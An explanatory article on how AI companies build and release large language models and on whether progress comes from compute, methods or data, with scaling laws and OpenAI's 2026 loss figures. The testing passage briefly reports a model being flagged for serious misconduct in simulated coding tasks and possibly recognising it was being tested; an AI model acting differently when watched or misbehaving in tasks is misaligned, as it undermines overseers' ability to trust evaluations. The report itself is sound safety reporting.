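# Deep learning advances at large technology companies and the power of deployed AI systems

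## How do large companies build and release an AI model?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its best-known products are assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is built around a large language model, which reads and writes text and computer code and often takes in images and sound. The company adds tools, permissions, safeguards and the computers that run the model. The model and these additions make up a deployed system.

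### Neural networks and their training

A language model is a neural network, which is a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by the network's parameters, or weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums (such as replacing negative values with zero), and passes the results to the next layer. The model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

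Training sets the parameters. They start as random numbers, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program feeds in a passage and compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then uses backpropagation to work out whether slightly increasing each parameter would have made the prediction better or worse. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the better direction and moves on to the next batch of text, repeating the process many thousands of times. Nobody enters facts or grammar rules by hand. The finished network's abilities are spread across its parameters, and engineers cannot read them as they would read ordinary software.

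Many of the largest models use a design called a mixture of experts, which lets them store a great deal without using all of it for each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for any one token. Some of its 108 layers each contain 512 blocks, or "experts", and a routing step selects 22 of them for each token.

### Loss and perplexity

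If a model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Its loss on a text is the average over all the tokens, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A model that gives every actual token probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which means its predictions are as uncertain as a guess between two equally likely tokens. If it gives one actual token probability 1/2 and the next 1/8, the average loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, since a token to which the model gave probability 1/1,000 adds 6.9 to the sum.

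Developers measure loss on text that they kept out of training, because a model could memorise the text it trained on. In a November 2026 post on its pretraining record, OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for its successor, GPT-4. If those figures are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.5, although users found the two models very different. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, which is easier to predict than a novel, so they cannot be compared with another company's loss on other text. Loss cannot fall to zero, because no text is fully predictable, and nobody knows how low it can go.

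### From raw data to a released product

Companies reveal little about how they build their strongest models. The stages of development are easiest to follow for Nemotron 3 Ultra, because NVIDIA, which mainly sells chips, published the model's parameters, its training recipes and much of its data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can illustrate what happens around a large commercial product.

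**Data.** OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. The text comes from partner organisations and from the web, through the public archive Common Crawl and OpenAI's own crawler. OpenAI also used text generated by its earlier models, examples of office work that it created with experienced professionals, and conversations from products such as ChatGPT, unless users had opted out. Filters screen the material for quality, illegal content and personal information.

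The choice of training data can affect test scores. NVIDIA generated new practice questions modelled on the training portions of public tests, not on the test questions themselves. In a trial on a related model, adding this material raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8% to 41.9%. The average mathematics score hardly changed. The GPQA gain may come partly from real knowledge and partly from familiarity with the format, and it is impossible to tell how much comes from each using the score alone.

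**Pretraining** is the long stage of next-token prediction. NVIDIA used 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety and then 5 trillion chosen for quality. After about 8 trillion tokens, the loss began to rise when it should have been falling. The engineers traced this to a time-saving change that made the program add up some of its corrections at lower numerical precision, so small contributions were lost in rounding. They returned to an earlier saved copy and restored the precision. The loss rose again at around 16 trillion tokens, and they never found the cause. They went back to about 15 trillion, began reducing the size of the training steps earlier than planned, and cut the whole run to 20 trillion tokens.

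The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet a dependable assistant. Many developers then add a shorter stage, called midtraining, that uses carefully selected material. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model with published data and methods, reports using 100 billion tokens for this stage, drawn from a pool of more than 2 trillion, to strengthen basic skills such as mathematics. NVIDIA added 33 billion tokens of training aimed mostly at very long documents, after which its model could take in a million tokens at once.

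In **post-training**, developers turn the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. NVIDIA began with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers and good work. Other AI models wrote many of these examples, including most of about 370,000 sessions of command-line work. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Finally, it trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as software engineering, search and office work, and used them to teach a single general model. When the general model wrote an answer, the relevant specialist supplied a correction for every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports a similar sequence, in which separate specialists were merged into one model.

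Pretraining uses far more tokens than the later stages of training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining and 45 billion in post-training. Post-training accounts for less than 1% of the tokens, but it can take a much larger share of the computation, because in reinforcement learning the model must first generate the attempts it learns from. NVIDIA had its model make 16 attempts at each task, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long.

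**Testing.** Developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and tasks, throughout training. For a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra, they also test whether the model is dangerous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass tests of its conduct before OpenAI's staff could use it, and their use was restricted at first. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged for serious misconduct about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable elsewhere, particularly if it may have recognised that it was being tested.

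**Release and inference.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a staged release, first to selected organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two forms of the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, so a person who tests only Fable sees less than the underlying model can do.

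Running a finished model, whose parameters no longer change, is called inference. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the system picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. OpenAI charges developers $10 per million tokens that GPT-6 Astra reads and $50 per million that it writes, so a 1,000-token answer costs about five cents, plus the cost of the question. While the model uses tools, separate programs check its reasoning and actions and can stop it.

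### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb puts it at

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, which makes 4 more. Inference needs only the first 2.

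For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. NVIDIA's widely used H100 chip could plausibly sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take about 475 years, and 100,000 chips would take less than two days if they lost no time in coordination. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, in its largest training run up to then.

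For a mixture of experts, *N* is the number of active parameters. The rule gives 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true totals are higher because the rule leaves out post-training, abandoned runs and the extra computation that long documents require.

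The same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, calculated that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best model for a given amount of training compute. Developers now use far more tokens per parameter because a smaller model, though it costs more to train to a given level, is cheaper each time someone uses it. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter for recent production systems, and Nemotron 3 Ultra had about 360 per active parameter.

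### How the work moved from universities to companies

*4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) describes an early neural network, the Perceptron of 1957, which learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. Its training took about 700,000 operations. The modern period began in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that can draw directly on the other tokens in a passage when processing each token. The design suits chips that do many calculations at once, and DeepSeek-V4 still uses a modified form of it.

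OpenAI then made transformers larger. GPT-3, in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. After post-training had taught such models to follow instructions, OpenAI released a successor to the general public as ChatGPT in November 2022. In September 2024 it released early versions of o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. By mid-2026, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), developers were judging their main releases mostly on long agent tasks and much less on exam-style questions.

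Training costs grew at every step. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it cost more than $100 million, as Henshall reports. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of measurements updated in November 2026, shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. In May 2026 Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) said that a leading model cost billions of dollars and counted only five companies that had been able to spend that much: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A university's research budget can cover two graphics cards but not billions of dollars, whereas a company can raise that money from investors or take it from a profitable older business, and hope to earn it back from customers.

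The companies could also buy or collect much of what they needed. Factories were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and a vast amount of text was already in digital form. This meant growth could be very fast once someone was willing to pay.

### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the strongest models on general release, and their order depends on the measure. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent score that combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The website Arena asks something else. Its users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The rankings for 23–29 November, from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table on a Chinese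 technology site, look like this for selected models:

| Company | Model | General ranking (score) | Web development ranking (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 (1527) | 4 (1769) |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 4 (1512) | below 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 (1502) | 1 (1822) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | below 10 | 7 (1761) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 26 (1484) | 21 (1671) |
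| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 27 (1483) | 17 (1683) |

The gaps between models are smaller than their ranks suggest. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 25 points in the general ranking, which under the usual formula for such scores means that voters would prefer it about 54% of the time. Votes also reflect what people like in a short exchange, which is a poor guide to how well an agent will do on a task that takes hours. Positions change quickly, too. Second Thoughts wrote in May that Google did not seem able to keep pace and that Meta had never produced a leading general-purpose model. Six months later, Google held the top three places in Arena's general ranking and Meta held the fourth.

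Some companies release open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own computers. The best of these trail closed models by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. DeepSeek-AI estimated that its own V4 model was three to six months behind in reasoning, which is almost the same range.

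Open models can be very large. On 26 July 2026 Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion in total and 104 billion active at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Few people own machines that could run it, so most users reach such models through a hosting service. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of tokens and American ones for 19% in the latest week of data available on 3 December, as UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports. American models led among ordinary consumers, with 81% of the app download market in the third quarter of 2026.

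## How much progress comes from computing power, and how much from better methods and data?

A model can be better than its predecessor because the developer used more computing power, better training methods or better data. Developers have usually changed all three at once, so researchers who want to separate the causes must compare many past models statistically or run experiments in which only one thing changes. They broadly agree that computing power accounts for a large part of the progress of the strongest models, but their estimates of how fast methods and data have improved differ by a factor of ten or more.

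### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and looked for a formula that predicts loss at the end of pretraining. They arrived at

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ,

where *L* is the loss, and *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the results.

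*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published values worse. The corrected version is

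*L* = 1.817 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366.

DeepMind trained two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with roughly the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00, for Gopher and 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97, for Chinchilla. Gopher had too little training text for its size. Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests and was much cheaper to run.

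An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a balance of model size and training text closer to Gopher's. It advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. This was an improvement in method because it produced a better model with the same compute.

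The formula also shows how quickly returns diminish. Giving Chinchilla ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take 100 times the compute and lower its predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.89. Another 100-fold increase in compute would lower it only to about 1.85, and no amount of compute could take it below *E*, which is 1.817. However, the constants hold only for a particular kind of model and data. A better design or better training text changes them, and the formula cannot be used to predict by how much.

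### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in total. By early 2026 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Most of the growth in compute came from companies spending more, and only a small part came from better chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied by the 3.5-fold yearly rise in training costs, this implies that compute grew about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the actual growth, although the periods do not match exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the improvement in chips at about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, but recent gains have been uneven. Performance per dollar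 hardly changed from 2023 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

### Effective compute

To put better methods on the same scale as more chips, researchers multiply the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a third of the compute, its relative efficiency is 3. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method then performs as well as a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one. Most estimates of this "algorithmic" efficiency also count gains from better data, so the term is loose.

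*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known measurement. It fits a scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had results on standard collections of text. In this law, each parameter and each token becomes worth a little more every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the period. Even so, the paper found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better methods had.

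Their calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that every laboratory is equally skilled at any given date and that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Later studies examined both assumptions.

### What separates the best models from the rest?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption of equal skill. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the training compute of each and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Then they fitted the equation

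ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ *C* + date effect + developer effect + remainder,

where *y* is the score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and *C* is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which unlike the score itself has no ceiling. The date effect captures progress that the whole field shared. The developer effect captures what one company consistently does better than others, and the remainder belongs to the individual model. According to the equation, ten times the compute would lift a score of 30% to about 49%.

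The top score in the data rose from 30.2% in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5).

| Cause | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Company know-how | +0.3 |
| Factors specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole rise. It also made up 77% of the first model's score and 88% of the second's in the sum of the equation's terms. This is the basis for the finding that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, meaning among the best models of each period.

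That share is probably too high for the real frontier. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 in under two years, whereas Epoch AI's trend implies little more than a tenfold rise. One reason is that Llama 2 was not the strongest model of its time. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and, by the usual estimate, used about 26 times as much training compute. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is also an outside estimate and may be far too large. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the least certain figures for closed models, and compute remained the largest cause of progress.

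The result also depends on which models are used to estimate the effect of compute. When the equation was fitted only to the larger models of major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase in compute would explain about two-thirds of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5.

Methods matter much more below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that scored at least 15% after the correction for guessing. The compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold among major developers during the period, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. Shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall.

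Each effect in the equation can be converted into a saving in compute. Dividing the date effect for the last period, 0.69, by 0.79 gives about 0.88, so shared progress was worth 10^0.88, or about 7.5 times the compute. Nearly all of this gain appeared between the first and second of the three periods, and none between the second and third, so it is not good evidence of a steady yearly rate. The differences between developers were larger, up to 61-fold. Even within one company, a model near the top of the efficiency range could match one near the bottom while using 41 times less compute.

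### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Mertens and colleagues also asked how much of the differences among all 809 models each cause explains. Because causes can work together, they divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes.

Suppose an old model scores 10. More compute alone would raise the score to 30, a better method alone to 12, and both together to 50.

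| Order | Gain from compute | Gain from method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Method first | 50 − 12 = 38 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 29 | 11 |

Of the full 40-point gain, the rule credits 29 points to compute and 11 to the method. Compute alone would have added 20 points, and the method alone would have added 2. The other 18 appear only when both are present, and the rule splits them equally. That is a fair convention, but other splits would also fit the scores. A developer who already had the compute would say the method was worth 20 points, because adding it raised the gain from 20 to 40.

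In the real analysis, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores among all the models and 45% among those of major developers. Company know-how accounts for 14–34%, depending on the selection of models, and shared progress for 3–10%. In the full set, 47% of the variation is specific to individual models, and the equation does not explain it. These shares are much lower than 80–90% because they describe why any two models differ, including small ones, and not why the best model scores so highly.

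The answer can change with the field and the period. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied the same rule to AlexNet, the Toronto team's image-recognition network that won a contest in 2012, and the later network ResNet-50. It attributed 65% of the reduction in error rate to algorithms and 35% to compute, although compute became more important in later years.

### Which inventions made training more efficient?

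In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the causes of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an older kind of network. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, such as better data, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

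The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. When the team trained both kinds of network at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The team extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level of notable models in 2023, where the advantage would be 352-fold. Switching from Kaplan's recipe to that of Hoffmann and colleagues multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale, and everything else multiplies it by about 2.6, for a total gain of 3,360-fold.

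The transformer and the better balance between model size and text account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more as a developer's compute grows. A further factor of 6.5 is unexplained and could come from data, many small inventions, or error in the extended curves. That error could be large, because the curves extend far beyond the data. The LSTMs had at most about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter essay, notes that their training runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. The curves extend to about 100,000 times that much compute.

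If the result holds, much of what looks like new invention is older inventions becoming more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers trained the same transformer design with more compute every year, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, even though the design had not changed, because the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases. Compared with a simpler transformer, its advantage would stay at a factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using an earlier version of the study, gives a projected efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 of 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

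### The case for better data

The experiments above mostly changed the model's design and kept the training text the same. In its essay, Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which would be hard to explain by changes in design.

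The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of the difference comes from data. Early developers trained on web pages with little selection. Later developers filter those pages heavily, add text written by other models, and pay experts to produce examples of the tasks they want a model to do well. Epoch AI's essay, which finds his case the most persuasive of its kind, notes that Surge AI, which supplies such data, had passed $1 billion in revenue.

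One way to save compute is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute someone else had already used to train the larger model, so part of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from that earlier compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer training text with those from newer model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations from different years, such as an old recipe with new text, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching to the newer text improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to the newer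 recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Making both changes was equivalent to about 15 times the compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, which is less than the product of the separate gains.

This is good evidence for small models, but the split could differ at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so careful selection of their text helps them more. A very large model needs so much text that a developer cannot discard most of what is available. Patel and Han also point out that many design improvements mainly made huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable or within the chips' memory. Experiments with small models do not measure that benefit. On the other hand, they did not include text written by models or by paid experts, which may be where companies have gained most.

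Estimates based on test scores can show faster progress than users would notice, because data that resembles a test can raise the score without improving the model as much at other work. NVIDIA's practice questions for GPQA may have had this effect.

### How fast do methods and data improve?

The yearly estimates now cover a very wide range.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and found a higher rate of algorithmic progress than the 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached a fixed level of performance with the least compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled one estimate of the cost of running models with three estimates for training.

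| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains traced to known inventions, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks | 6× |
| Epoch AI | The essay's best guess for all training | 10× (range 2–50×) |
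| MIRI | Catching up with a fixed level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

Some of these estimates differ because they measure different things. The high ones include gains from post-training and distillation, while the low ones are based on small models or a short list of inventions. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* also showed that, for image models, the measured pace can change about tenfold depending on the level of performance chosen as the target.

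Statistical bias is another possible cause. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, considers the case where the most skilled laboratories of a given year tend to use less compute. Small models then do unusually well, which makes compute look less useful than it is and inflates the estimate of how much later progress came from methods. If the skilled laboratories tend to use more compute, that estimate is too low. His summary, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, gives weak evidence that the 2024 estimate was nine times too high. The developer effects used by Mertens and colleagues remove part of this bias, but not the part caused by differences in skill that change over time.

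Steven Byrnes is more sceptical still. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the transformer's growing advantage at scale. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correct settings for training it, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He counts better data separately and agrees that it has been important.

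Byrnes also suspects that some company figures count the same gain twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. It buys more chips, the larger system is harder to coordinate, and that share drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%, making the system 1.5 times as efficient. Counting all the new chips as growth in compute already includes that gain, so adding it again as an efficiency improvement counts it twice.

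As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. This breakdown is a guess, and he writes that he has no experience of training language models. It does show that several smaller improvements can multiply into a large fall in cost.

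Even a low estimate of 1.57-fold a year means a doubling about every 18 months, which is fast by ordinary standards. For pretraining over the long run, the evidence best supports rates of two- or threefold a year. The higher estimates may well be right for recent years, when developers put far more effort into post-training and data, but they are based on few models and uncertain compute figures.

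### Why both claims can be true

Compute can explain most of the difference even though methods improve severalfold a year, because compute has grown severalfold a year as well. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Compute accounts for 59% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied gains into added ones. The imbalance is far greater in the data of Mertens and colleagues. Shared methods improved 7.5-fold in about a year and a half, but the compute of the top-scoring model grew 5,000-fold.

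If methods and data improve efficiency tenfold a year, as the higher estimates suggest, compute would supply only 41% of the growth. By a different measure, the split is also close to even. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, came from better software and the rest from compute.

The two claims also tend to describe different tasks. A company that wants to match last year's best model can use everything the field has learned since, so it may need only a fraction of the compute. To build the best model this year, it has to compete with companies that know most of the same methods. Many of them will also have more compute than before, so it will need more too. This is how Mertens and colleagues could find both that better methods cut the compute needed for a modest score 50-fold and that compute still determined who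 had the highest score.

Finally, some of the gain comes from compute and methods together, like the 18 points in the Shapley example. The transformer improves results far more with 2023's compute than with 2017's, and an LSTM would have achieved far less than a transformer with 2023's compute. Such gains will be attributed to compute if a study holds the method fixed, and to the method if it holds compute fixed at a high level.

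Most of this evidence comes from pretraining and from models that answer without first reasoning at length. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their data, compute remained the largest cause of progress at the frontier, but its share fell. Their data end in March 2025, well before the rapid fall in pretraining loss that OpenAI recorded in 2026.

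## Why did pretraining improve so quickly in 2026?

For almost three years OpenAI's base models hardly got better at predicting text, and then in 2026 they improved very quickly. This became public in November 2026, when the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of its models' losses since GPT-3.5, figures that companies usually keep secret. OpenAI mainly credits its long-term research and investment in computing power. Outsiders have suggested that the company was making up for earlier failures, that AI had begun to help design new models, or that the chart exaggerates the change.

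### The published losses

OpenAI measured every base model's loss on the same unseen snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and then below 0.8 in 2026. The model that began to solve famous open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76.

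These numbers are easier to grasp as probabilities. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the actual next token an average probability of *e*^−0.99, or 37%. A loss of 0.76 means *e*^−0.76, or 47%. (The average here is the geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together and takes the root.)

The gain of ten percentage points applies to every token. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so over 100 tokens the difference of 0.23 in loss adds up to 23. The newer model would therefore assign the exact passage a probability about 10 billion (*e*²³) times as high as GPT-3.5 would.

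### The bend in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, of the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models. It fits two connected straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and about 11 months at the later one.

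The ratio of seven is approximate, because the second line covers less than a year and only a handful of models, and the first line averages two very different periods. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then stayed almost level until GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GPT-4 came out within about a year of GPT-3.5, so OpenAI had seen a fast fall before. Loss fell much more than seven times as fast in 2026 as it did during the level period.

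### Why loss should normally fall more slowly each year

Loss usually follows a power law in compute, which Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the reducible loss, meaning the part above the unavoidable minimum *E*, by the same percentage. As an example, take

*L* − *E* = *k*/*C*^0.05,

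where *L* is loss, *C* is training compute and *k* is a constant. If compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible loss is multiplied each year by 5^−0.05, or about 0.92, so it shrinks by about 8%. If it started at 0.40, it would fall by 0.031 in the first year, 0.029 in the second and 0.026 in the third. Each year's fall is smaller because it is 8% of a smaller number.

Better methods do not change this pattern if they also improve at a steady rate. If efficiency also grew threefold a year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year and the reducible loss would shrink by about 13% a year, but each year's fall would still be smaller than the last. The curve bends downwards only if effective compute starts growing faster or makes a one-off jump.

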